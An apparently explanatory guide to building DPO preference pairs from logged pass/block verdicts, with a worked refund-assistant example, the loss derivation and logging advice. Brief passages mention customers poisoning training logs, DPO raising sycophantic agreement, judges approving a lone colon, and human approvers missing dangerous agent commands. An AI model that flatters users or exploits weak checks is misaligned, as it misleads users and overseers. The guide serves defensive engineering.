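# Turning Accepted and Rejected Production Outputs into Preference Pairs for Fine-Tuning

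## Gate decisions and preference training

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same input, one that the model should become more likely to give and one that it should become less likely to give. Usually a person makes each pair by reading two responses and picking the better one. Production logs are another possible source, because many companies that run language models check each output before it takes effect and log the result. An output that passed the check could serve as the preferred response and one that was blocked as the rejected response, so a few months of ordinary operation may produce a large training set that nobody had to label by hand. The quality of that training set depends on what the check measures and on what DPO assumes about its pairs.

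### Governed runs and gates

An online shop might use an assistant that reads customer emails and writes refund orders, each with an order number, an amount and a reason. Before any money moves, every refund order goes through a gate, which is an automatic or human check that determines whether the output may take effect. A governed run consists of one email, the refund order the assistant wrote for it and the gate's logged decision. This decision, called the verdict, is either pass or block.

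*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) assumes that a single completion either is or is not acceptable under the deployment policy. The system can then show it, refuse, regenerate or escalate. The gate's verdict can be wrong in two ways: a false pass is a bad output that the gate accepted, and a false block is a good output that it stopped. Other writers use different terms and disagree on what "false positive" means. Gupta and Joshi (2026) use it for a false pass in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers in reinforcement learning. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of model judges at the education company MagicSchool, uses it for an alarm about an output that was fine.

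*AgentTune* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a software library for agents that use tools, provides all four common kinds of gate in one workflow system. The system also appends every run to an audit log.

The simplest gate is a format or schema validator, which checks that the required fields are present and that their values have the right type and range. It takes very little compute and gives the same result every time. It doesn't check whether the contents are true, so a £400 refund for a £40 kettle can pass. For this reason, Agno's *Preference data for RLHF*, part of the documentation for an agent framework, advises developers to verify extracted facts against the source separately.

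A rule or test goes further and checks a stated property, for example that the refund does not exceed the price of the order. That rule stops the £400 refund, but it does not check anything else, such as whether the customer wanted a replacement instead of money. Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, built a supervisor for a financial compliance agent that blocks any answer without a citation to the rulebook. On 12 tasks with a weak baseline agent, the supervisor cut the rate of unsafe actions from 0.33 to 0.08. In two later pilots with a language model, it never intervened, partly because the model cited some provision in every answer and the supervisor did not check whether the citation was relevant. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns of the same gap in web agents, where a check that a form went through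 will accept a form full of wrong values.

Tests can also be too strict. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examined test suites for code that language models had written. The suites hardly ever accepted a wrong program, but they accepted only 4–44% of the correct ones. In one closer study, most failures came from suites that ran properly but had wrong expected outputs. Such a gate would fill the log with blocked outputs that should have passed.

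A model judge is a language model that reads the output against a written rubric. It can check things that are hard to put into a rule, like whether the stated reason for a refund matches the customer's complaint. It cannot take account of facts missing from its prompt, and surface features can sway it. Gupta and Joshi note that some judges approve a response that consists of a single colon. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one study in their survey found 33.6% false passes and 16.2% false blocks for a model judge, compared with no false passes and 10.4% false blocks for a rule-based checker. Judges tend to lean towards accepting, but one scoring model passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and blocked 39.2% of correct ones. These figures come from mathematics and from checkers used in training, so they are a poor guide to the error rates to expect on refunds. The survey also found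 that the direction of the errors depends more on what the checker tests and who built it than on the family it belongs to, which probably holds for refunds too.

The fourth kind is a human approver, who can in principle consider much more than what is on the screen. In practice, approval becomes a habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier, so a careful owner might well do better. Those caveats don't as easily explain why the catch rate fell from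 about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Users are more selective about the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. So a human verdict depends on what the person is reviewing and how much they have already reviewed. It may not even reflect a person's judgment. In the system that Lyngkhoi and colleagues describe, a review that nobody completes in time counts as a failure, and the output does not go through.

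### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method. The standard approach at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback: collect human choices between responses, train a separate reward model to predict them, then use reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards high predicted reward. DPO replaces the last two steps with one loss function, which training makes as small as it can:

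$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta\,\bigl[c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The quantity $c(x,y)$, the log-ratio, is the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model to the model in training:

$$c(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected response ($w$ for "win", $l$ for "lose"). The model in training has weights $\theta$ and assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to the whole response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen and is normally a copy of the model as it was when training started. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any real number to one between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average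 over all the pairs. All logarithms are natural.

The formula comes from a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

Suppose now that someone wants the language model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution:

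$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and scales them up where the reward is high. $Z(x)$ is the normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response to $x$, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model, with $c$ now the change from the reference model to this best one:

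$$r(x,y) = \beta\,c(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

When both responses answer the same input, their rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ term, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. This leaves the DPO expression inside $\sigma$, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices. The term cancels because $Z$ depends on the input and not on the response, as *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit in its derivation.

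With two different inputs, $x$ and $x'$, the difference in reward is

$$\beta\,\bigl[c(x,y_w) - c(x',y_l)\bigr] + \beta\,\bigl[\log Z(x) - \log Z(x')\bigr]$$

and the last term stays. It is large when the reference model already does well on one input and badly on the other. The DPO loss has no place for it, so training would shift the model's probabilities to make up for a difference that lies in the inputs, which is why a good refund for one email and a bad refund for another make a poor pair.

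This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate the loss. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked. The chosen response refunds £40 and the rejected response refunds £400. The table gives the log-probability of each response under the two models partway through training.

| Response | Reference model | Model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of £40 (chosen) | −12.0 | −11.0 | +1.0 |
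| Refund of £400 (rejected) | −11.0 | −14.0 | −3.0 |

The reference model assigned a higher probability to the wrong refund than to the right one. Before the first training step, both changes were zero and the loss was −log σ(0), or 0.693. Now the changes differ by 4.0. With β = 0.1, the value inside σ is 0.4, σ(0.4) is about 0.599, and the loss is 0.513. This pair's gradient is also smaller, because it is scaled by σ(−0.4), which is about 0.401, down from 0.5 at the start. The scaling factor is largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

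The starting value of 0.693 is useful when reading training logs, because a final loss close to it can mean that the model barely changed. One adapter that Sarkar trained, on 20 pairs for 30 steps, finished with a loss of 0.69 and produced no measurable change in behaviour. The constant β matters just as much, because at β = 5.0 a difference of only 0.08 between the two changes would have brought the loss down to the same 0.513. The model could then satisfy the pair while hardly moving from the reference.

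The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If they had been −1.0 and −5.0, the loss would still be 0.513, even though the correct refund would have become less likely than before. This may help explain a result from *PinSieve* (2026). *PinSieve* describes a production system for sorting content by quality, whose developers tried many DPO-style variants on top of supervised fine-tuning and found negligible gains and some instability. They suspect this happened because their system acts on the score of a single decision token, whereas preference training adjusts the relative likelihood of whole responses.

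### How developers use DPO in 2026

Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO as a replacement for reinforcement learning and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO now more often precedes reinforcement learning than replaces it. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of post-training. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was trained in that order, on about 2.9 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for DPO. The peak learning rate for DPO was more than a thousand times smaller than for supervised fine-tuning, and β was 5.0. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes one epoch of DPO after distillation from a larger model and before reinforcement learning, with the log-ratios averaged over response length.

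Many of these pairs involve no human choice. Each Instella-MoE pair contains a response from a 32-billion-parameter model, marked as chosen, and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, marked as rejected. The dataset comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), whose developers recast preference tuning as a way to gain capability, on the view that the quality gap within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. This suggests that pairs need not record anyone's taste, which is encouraging for teams that have logged accept and reject decisions. But a model can also learn other differences between chosen and rejected responses from DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model agreed sycophantically more than twice as often after its DPO stage, and that reinforcement learning did not undo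 the change.

Commercial services recommend a similar sequence. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* advises supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, then preference tuning from that checkpoint. OpenAI gives the same advice in its DPO guide, but it is winding down its fine-tuning platform, and eligible existing customers can create training jobs only until 6 January 2027. For agents, NVIDIA's *DPO with NeMo Customizer* describes software that generates several candidates at each decision point and makes pairs from them, so the responses already share an input. Verma comes closest to using a production log. For a web agent, Verma places DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and takes the preferences from a guardrail's pass or fail verdicts.

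### Verdicts and preference labels

A verdict compares one output with a threshold, while a preference label records a human's judgment of which of two responses to the same input is better. Each leaves out information that the other records. Suppose the assistant writes two correct refund orders for the cracked kettle, one with a clear reason and one with a garbled reason. A person would choose the first, but if the gate passes both, the log does not record that preference. If instead one order refunds £400 and the other £4,000, a person can still say which is better, but the label will not show that both are unacceptable.

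DPO has the same limitation. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same preferences, and to the same best model, if they differ by an amount that depends only on the input. Adding five points to the reward of every response to the kettle email changes no preference labels, but it may raise several responses above the gate's threshold. The gate's verdicts therefore contain information about absolute quality that DPO cannot use.

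Gate decisions imply an order between two responses only when the gate passed one and blocked the other for the same input. The passed response should be better, provided that both verdicts are right and the threshold didn't change between them, but the decisions don't show how much better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an assistant that makes recommendations about patients, with a safety critic that scores each one. Recommendations scored 0.7 or above become chosen responses, and those below become rejected ones. A pair scored 0.71 and 0.69 would then look the same as a pair scored 0.99 and 0.05. The book also describes every critic decision as producing a preference pair, but one decision labels only one response, and a pair needs a second response to the same patient's case.

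Direct comparison is not always a better source of preferences than scoring responses singly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had language models judge the same responses both ways. On a ten-point scale, the average scores of the two responses differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither difference was significant. When the same judges had to compare the responses, they still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall between the two methods. Many of the models it tested gave every response the same score, so every possible pair was a tie. When a model did vary its scores, single scoring could be clearly better than comparison.

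Gate verdicts also fit the Bradley-Terry model somewhat poorly. The model always gives the worse response some chance of winning, but a schema validator will pass a well-formed output over a malformed one every time. Xia and colleagues point out that when preferences are nearly deterministic, DPO may overfit the pairs and effectively ignore the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### The refund gate in numbers

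Suppose the shop has logged 10,000 governed runs. In 8,000 of them the refund order was good, meaning a careful reviewer with all the facts would have approved it, and in 2,000 it was bad. The gate passes 95% of the good orders and 20% of the bad ones.

| | Good output | Bad output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate passed | 7,600 | 400 (false passes) | 8,000 |
| Gate blocked | 400 (false blocks) | 1,600 | 2,000 |
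| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The columns of the table show the gate's error rates, which are 20% of bad orders passed and 5% of good orders blocked. The rows show the make-up of the log, where 5% of passed outputs are bad and 20% of blocked outputs are good. These two kinds of percentage are easy to confuse here because the figures are the same, but they match only because the number of good orders happens to equal the number that passed.

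The make-up of the log matters for training, and it depends on both the gate and how often the assistant is wrong. If only 10 of the 10,000 orders were bad, the same gate would block about 500 good orders and 8 bad ones, so roughly 98% of the blocked outputs would be good. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* reports a similar problem at MagicSchool, where real failures had become so rare that a false-alarm rate of even 1% was enough for false alarms to far outnumber them.

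The shop's log contains only the totals in the table's right-hand column, 8,000 runs passed and 2,000 blocked. Splitting either total into good and bad runs requires a judgment from outside the gate. If the shop treats the gate's verdicts as correct, 400 wrong refunds become candidates for chosen responses and 400 correct refunds become candidates for rejected ones. The proportions in the finished pairs may differ from these because of selection bias, since some runs are more likely than others to enter the training data.

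## What to record during each run

A preference pair needs the text of two outputs and the input that produced them, so a count of how many refund orders the gate passed or blocked is not enough to build one. Judging whether the pair is reliable requires more information, such as which version of the gate checked each output and whether a person changed the output afterwards. Most of this information is easy to save during the run, and some of it is impossible to recover later.

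Suppose the assistant first answered the cracked-kettle email with a £400 refund, the gate blocked it, and the assistant tried again with £40. The log should contain a separate record for each attempt:

| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Run and attempt number | Run 5512, attempt 1 | Run 5512, attempt 2 |
| Exact input and context | Instructions, email, order details | The same, plus the gate's message about attempt 1 |
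| Full output | Refund £400, item arrived cracked | Refund £40, item arrived cracked |
| Verdict | Block | Pass |
| Decided by | Refund rules | Refund rules |
| Reason | Refund exceeds the £40 paid | All rules passed |
| Gate version | Rules, version 14 | Rules, version 14 |
| Model version and sampling settings | Assistant 3.1, temperature 0.7 | Assistant 3.1, temperature 0.7 |
| Human edit | None | None |
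| Probability of human review | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Permission to train | Yes | Yes |

### What each field is for

The recorded input has to be the text the model received, including its instructions and any details the system looked up. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares logging methods on ten criteria, including whether the log contains the inputs and results of each operation. Identifiers, timestamps and status codes alone don't meet that criterion. A link to the customer's order is also a poor substitute, because the order changes once the refund goes out.

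Formatting can matter as much as content. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) trained a model whose prompts ended with an empty reasoning block during generation, but the standard template left that block out of finished examples. Without a correction, the training software would have cut the first few tokens from every response.

A retry often has a different input from the first attempt. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions before they run and turns each denial into a message telling the model not to try the same thing another way. An output written after that message responds to a longer prompt than the blocked output did. DPO assumes that both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so the log has to include the model's full input for each attempt.

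Saving the full output matters most when the gate blocks it, because blocked outputs are the candidates for rejected responses. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) describes a log that includes every attempted proof step, successful or not. Rerunning the model with the same settings does not reliably recover lost text. Lyu and Rahmani fixed the random seed for each response and still could not count on identical text across runs on Apple hardware, so they treated the stored responses as the dataset. For their model judge, they kept only a hash of each raw output, a short code that can confirm a text is unchanged but cannot reproduce it, so nobody can now read what the judge wrote.

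The reason should include the result of every check. In *Davinci-Tool* (2026), an agent's attempt succeeds only if it meets all of a task's requirements, and the log stores the result for each requirement separately. The rule stage in AgentTune instead stops at the first rule that fails. A refund order blocked by the first of five rules might satisfy all of the other four or none. The shop should mark those four as "not checked", or it may later mistake them for passes.

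The gate version lets the shop separate verdicts given under different standards. If version 13 permitted refunds up to twice the order price and version 14 did not, the same £60 refund for the kettle would be recorded as a pass one month and a block the next. A version number is reliable only if someone updates it every time the gate changes. Lyu and Rahmani use a stricter method for the language model that helps label their data. They compute a hash from the model's revision, its instructions, the decoding settings, the code and the software versions, and stored results cannot be reused under a different hash. With this method, a model judge's hash would change after even a one-word edit to the rubric.

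The model version shows whether an output is on-policy (from the model now in training) or from an older model. Sampling settings belong in the same record because a higher temperature produces more varied outputs and probably more blocked ones. The theorem prover's log also lists the smaller models that rank and select material for the main model. The shop's log would likewise include whatever retrieves the order details.

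Attempt numbers distinguish a retry from a second email about the same kettle. Systems can easily log such counts incorrectly. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports a pilot with 23 sessions in which the logged conversation length and turn index agreed only 82.6% of the time.

When a reviewer edits an output, the log should include both versions. Suppose the assistant writes a £45 refund, the reviewer changes it to £40, and the order goes through. If the system overwrites the original and records a pass, the £40 refund will be wrongly attributed to the assistant in the training data. Keeping both versions also preserves a direct comparison for the same email, which is hard to get.

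The recorded probability of human review has to come from the rule that selects runs for review. The shop might have a person review 2% of ordinary orders and every order above £200. Later corrections for selection bias need those probabilities, 2% and 100%, which can't be worked out from the reviewed runs alone. The health-coaching pilot estimated similar probabilities afterwards, for the system's choices of tool and style, and was off by an average of about 16 percentage points for tools and 5 for style. Even a 5-point error is more than twice the size of a 2% review probability.

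Some evidence about an order arrives weeks later, for example when a customer disputes the amount. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a service that logs each decision when the system makes it and joins the outcome to it later. The shop can use the run number to join a dispute to its run in the same way. It should add the dispute as a new entry and leave the original verdict unchanged, so that the record still shows what the gate did.

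### How AgentTune collects training data

AgentTune, the agent library from Lexsi Labs, includes a system for decision workflows called DECIDE. The library's CollectRunner component converts DECIDE runs into training data in the format that a chosen training method needs. Besides DPO pairs, it can write records for binary classifier optimisation, which trains on single outputs labelled good or bad. Each binary record consists of the input, the label, the verdict and a workflow identifier, so the model version, gate version and reason would have to come from another source.

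Lyngkhoi and colleagues report that AgentTune's two functions for extracting training data from DECIDE's audit log, one for DPO pairs and one for binary labels, both return nothing. CollectRunner works because it reads the state of each run while that state is still in memory. A company that had used DECIDE for six months without CollectRunner could therefore have a complete audit log but no working built-in way to extract pairs from it. Anyone planning to train on production decisions should test the export on a few dozen runs before relying on the log.

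AgentTune's event log is a separate step-by-step record of what an agent did. When the library retries a failed task or searches through several possible actions, the log keeps only the path that the agent finally took. The kettle run would appear as a £40 refund, with no trace of the £400 attempt. Lyngkhoi and colleagues acknowledge that the missing branches are the negative examples that preference training needs, and they call this omission the largest open item in the log's design.

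The event log stores human corrections as observations, the same category as information from the agent's environment, so a trainer cannot tell a reviewer's correction from an ordinary status message. AgentTune also gives observations zero weight in the loss when it converts the log for supervised fine-tuning, so the model would get the corrected refund as context but would not learn to write it.

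Customers write much of what ends up in such a log, so an attacker could use it to influence training. Lyngkhoi and colleagues advise companies to treat the data as possibly manipulated and to curate it before training, because the library's deployment check would approve a model that had improved on a poisoned test set. Recording the source of each input would let the shop remove everything from a suspicious account.

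### Timeouts and technical failures

AgentTune blocks an output when its human review expires, which is sensible when money is at stake. The library records the decision as "timeout", but an export that copies only the final denial would label the output as bad even though no one had read it.

Suppose 100 of the shop's 2,000 blocked outputs were blocked because their reviews expired. If those orders were like the average order, 80 of them would be correct refunds. Dropping all 100 would leave 1,900 blocked outputs, 320 of them good, and reduce the share of good outputs from 20% to about 17%. The shop could do this without any new judgments, provided the log distinguishes timeouts from rejections.

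AgentEnsemble, an agent framework, does the opposite by default. Its *Human-in-the-Loop Review* documentation says that after a timeout, the agent continues as if the person had approved. The same unread refund would then become a candidate for a chosen response. A company that switches from one system to another could reverse the meaning of its unreviewed cases without noticing. Reviews can also end when they reach a maximum number of rounds, as Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes.

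Technical failures can also be mistaken for verdicts on the model's work. If a tool crashes in AgentTune's simplest test environment, the library records an error and gives the step a reward of −1.0, the same as if the agent had asked for a tool that doesn't exist. One of the library's automatic judges returns zero whenever the judge itself fails. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving infrastructure failures out of its outcome log.

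Leaving failures out of the log can skew it, because they may cluster in certain kinds of input. Lyu and Rahmani tested their labelling model on 200 prompts and got unusable output for eight. All eight were among the 22 prompts that the test set marked as harmful and about self-harm. In those cases, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support when it should have filled in a form. Lyu and Rahmani recorded the failures, so the gap in their data is visible. If they had skipped them, the log would have contained fewer difficult cases, with no sign that any were missing.

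A separate status field solves most of this. Its values could be "judged", "timed out", "cancelled" and "technical failure", and only judged outputs would receive training labels. Jin and colleagues apply a similar rule to agent actions in *Agentao*, where every attempted action gets a decision record and a denied or cancelled action must never look like one that ran successfully. They don't measure how well the design works, but the distinction is easy to adopt.

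### Storing how each label was derived

Even a complete run record doesn't show how verdicts were turned into a preference label for a pair. Lyu and Rahmani designed their labelling method so that anyone can retrace that step. A language model first fills in a form about each prompt and response, recording a topic and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the request asks for a specific method and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules then convert the form into one of five verdicts, ranked from helpful compliance (best) to harmful compliance (worst). The response with the higher verdict becomes the chosen one. The method stores the completed form, the rule that applied, both verdicts and the ranking.

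Of the 481 candidate pairs, 11 had two responses with equal verdicts and another 5 had at least one response that fell outside every rule, which left 465 pairs for training. All 465 labels and all 16 exclusions were recomputed from the stored records without calling the language model again.

In one pair, the prompt is a request for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. One response provides them and the other is a refusal. The model classified the topic as harmless, so the answer ranked above the refusal under the rules. A person who disagrees can point to the topic, the description of either response, the rule or the ranking, and change only that part.

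The shop could use derivations in the same way. Suppose its rule against excessive refunds compared each refund with the price before delivery charges, and so blocked valid refunds that included delivery. If the shop stores the price, the refund and the rule with every label, it can correct the rule and recompute the affected labels in minutes. If the log contains only "block", someone has to read the old emails to find the mistakes.

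The derivations also revealed a problem that would not have been visible in the final labels. In an earlier version of the method, the language model wrote a separate description of the prompt for each response, and in 291 of the 481 pairs the two descriptions differed. When Lyu and Rahmani used one description per prompt, 65 of the 465 labels reversed. Models trained on the new labels had a refusal rate on harmless prompts about 3 percentage points lower than models trained on the old ones.

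A reproducible label may still be wrong. The language model agreed with a six-person panel about 76% of the time on whether a prompt asked for step-by-step instructions, excluding ties and unusable output. In most of its errors, it found such a request where the panel had not. Storing each label's derivation makes these errors easier to find, but someone still has to review the labels.

Lyu and Rahmani also gave the same language model a plain description of the rules and asked it to judge each response directly. It gave both responses the same verdict in 22 of the 465 pairs. In the other 443, it agreed with the rule-based label in 350 and reversed it in 93, or 21%, which is a lot of disagreement for one model working from one set of rules.

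The two sets of labels differed most in how they treated refusals. The rules put a justified refusal first in 84 of the 443 pairs, and the judge did so in only 11. Even so, models trained on the judge's labels refused more of the harmless test prompts (45.6%) than models trained on the rule-based labels (40.5%). Both groups refused about 85% of toxic prompts, with no detectable difference between them.

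This shows that the choice of labelling method can noticeably change a model's behaviour even when the responses are identical. It doesn't show that rules are better than judges in general, because the pairs were selected with the rule-based method and nobody established which of the 93 disputed labels were correct. Each rule-based label can be traced to particular attributes, while the judge gives only a verdict.

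### Personal data and permission to train

A log detailed enough for training also contains a lot of personal information. AgentTune's example of data collection is an identity check at a bank, where the input begins with an applicant's name, date of birth and income. Lyngkhoi and colleagues warn that these details and the applicant's employer pass unredacted through the audit log into the retraining data. The component that writes the log has no place to attach a redaction step, so a company has to remove personal details before they reach it.

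Redacting inputs and outputs separately can damage training pairs. If the shop deleted the order number from the kettle email but left it in the refund order, the model would learn to produce order numbers that appear nowhere in its input. The shop can avoid this by replacing the real number with the same invented one in both places. The amounts should usually stay, because the task depends on them. The gate needs the real details, so the shop should make the redacted copy after the verdict and restrict access to the original. Jin and colleagues likewise redact the events their system shows to other software, but still advise treating its replay logs as sensitive.

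Even after redacting the data, the shop needs to establish whether it may train on them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one. A customer who asks for a refund supplies data so that the shop can handle the refund, and training a model is a further purpose. The shop needs to establish that training is compatible with the original purpose or obtain consent, and it also needs a legal basis for the training. Replacing names with codes helps its case, but the data remain personal while the shop can link the codes to customers. If an outside supplier runs the assistant for the shop, it may generally use the data only as the shop instructs, so access to the logs does not by itself entitle it to train its own models.

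Permission can differ from one run to the next, so each record should name the terms or consent that applied on that date. It should also include a reference that lets the shop find and delete a customer's data on request. Lyu and Rahmani similarly list the copyright licence for every source of prompts. Thirty of their 465 pairs come from a collection whose licence forbids commercial use, and another four come from one with no licence in its original repository. A company that wanted to reuse the dataset would know to examine those 34 pairs first.

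## Matching passed and blocked outputs into pairs

A typical production system writes one output for each input, but DPO needs two. If the shop's assistant wrote one refund order for each of the 10,000 emails, the log would contain 8,000 passed orders, 2,000 blocked orders and no preference pairs. The missing output can come from a retry, a human correction, another run that reached the same point, or new samples from the model. The shop could also pair outputs from different emails, but these pairs would be the least useful, even though this method would produce by far the most of them.

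### Blocked attempts and passed retries

Many systems let the model try again after a block. If the retry passes, it becomes the chosen response and the blocked attempt becomes the rejected one. If the assistant retried 1,000 of the 2,000 blocked orders and the gate passed 600 of the retries, the shop would get 600 pairs without generating any new outputs.

The problem, as in run 5512, is that the retry's prompt usually also contains the gate's message about the first attempt, and such messages can reveal a lot. *Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that checks whether a phone agent's last action worked. When the model finds a failure, the agent's next prompt includes the previous action, an account of what went wrong and an instruction not to repeat the same coordinates or text.

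If each response keeps its own prompt, the $\log Z$ terms in the DPO derivation no longer cancel. Training would also make the £40 refund more likely after an error message, but would do little to prevent the same mistakes on first attempts.

To rebuild a common input, the shop can do the following for each pair:

1. Use the exact input saved for the first attempt as the prompt for both responses.
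2. Remove any reference to the gate's message from the retry, such as "corrected amount". If the rest no longer reads properly, drop the pair.
3. Check that the original input contains every fact the retry relies on. If the £40 price appeared only in the gate's message, the pair would train the assistant to guess prices.
4. Run the current gate on both responses with the original input, because a model judge may have read the error message too.
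5. Recalculate both log-probabilities under the reference model, and discard any values cached from the old prompts.

The rebuilt pair is valid for DPO, but the assistant wrote the chosen response with help from the gate's message. In the earlier made-up example, the £40 refund had a log-probability of −12.0 given the original prompt. After the gate's message, it might be −4.0. This gap is partly desirable, because the shop wants the assistant to produce the £40 refund without help. But if the gap is very large, the model would almost never write the retry from the original prompt, and fresh samples are a better source of chosen responses.

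The shop could instead put both responses after the error message, since the gate would presumably block the £400 refund again. This also gives DPO a common input, but it only teaches the assistant not to repeat an answer that the gate has just rejected. That is worth teaching only if the assistant often does so.

### Blocked drafts and human corrections

A reviewer who blocks a £45 refund and changes it to £40 supplies both halves of a pair. The £45 draft is the rejected response, the £40 correction is the chosen one, and both answer the same email. If reviewers corrected 150 of the blocked orders, the shop would have up to 150 more pairs. Verma accepts pairs of failed and fixed actions as DPO data, but excludes them from reinforcement learning methods whose formulas assume that the model in training generated every output.

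Corrections, like retries, can rely on facts missing from the assistant's input. The reviewer may have phoned the customer or remembered an earlier complaint, and the assistant cannot learn to use information it never receives. The corrected order should also go through the automatic rules, because reviewers make typing errors.

Style is harder to control. Every chosen response in this group contains human writing and every rejected one comes entirely from the model, so DPO can pick up any consistent difference between them. If reviewers tend to shorten the stated reason or add their initials, the assistant may learn those habits along with the right amounts. The shop could keep the assistant's wording and correct only the error, in this case changing £45 to £40. That removes the style differences but leaves two nearly identical responses, which DPO can handle badly for reasons explained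 below.

### Agent steps matched on the same state

An agent that takes many steps may reach the same point in several runs and act differently each time. Verma uses this to build pairs from a guardrail's verdicts on each step a web agent takes. The log stores each action with its verdict, the reason for it, the agent's goal, the page's address and a hash of the page's structure. Verma's code groups steps with the same goal, address and hash, then pairs passing actions with failing ones in each group. In Verma's example, the goal calls for high priority, so setting the priority field to "High" is the chosen response and setting it to "Low" is the rejected one.

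The simpler alternative is to use a whole successful run as the chosen response and a whole failed run as the rejected one. But this makes sensible steps that occur only in the failed run less likely, and long runs usually have many of them. Verma argues that if a failed run contains nine sensible steps and one mistake, the model would learn to avoid all ten. That slightly overstates the problem, because if both runs open with identical steps, those steps cancel in the DPO loss.

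In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared Tree-Guided Preference Optimization (TGPO) with ordinary DPO on 50 Chinese shopping tasks. TGPO succeeded 78.6% of the time and DPO 72.1%, a gap of 6.5 percentage points, or about three tasks. Verma cites TGPO for the claim that whole-run pairs lower the success rate by about 6.5%, but this result doesn't support it because both methods used step-level labels.

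A fairer test in the same paper uses KTO, a method that trains on single outputs labelled good or bad. Chen and colleagues trained with run-level labels and with step-level labels, and compared the results. Step-level labels raised success from 72.9% to 77.6% on the shopping tasks and from 27.1% to 34.4% on 300 tasks from real websites. They also found label conflicts in 27% and 39% of the raw data, where the same action in the same state counted as correct in one run and incorrect in another. These results support labelling steps, but they don't measure how much DPO loses with whole-run pairs.

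#### Same page, different history

Two steps can match on address, page hash and goal and still call for different actions. Suppose two runs of the refund assistant reach the same order page with the same goal. In one run, the assistant has already read a note that the customer received £15 for the damage, so the right refund is £25. In the other, there was no such note, so the right refund is £40. Pairing these steps would teach the assistant to ignore the note.

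Verma's code makes this easy to miss, because it attaches the passing step's prompt to both actions. If the failing action followed a different history, the pair will contain an action the model never took from that prompt. The printed code also doesn't check that the two steps come from different runs. An agent could fail on a page, read the guardrail's message and then succeed on the same page, and pairing those two steps would bring back the retry problem.

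Some reinforcement learning methods also compare actions taken in the same state, so researchers have measured how often the histories leading to those states match. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) finds repeated states with a hash lookup, without extra runs. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found that such comparisons become biased when the histories differ. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, about 90% of steps shared their current state with another step, but only 9% also shared the previous four states.

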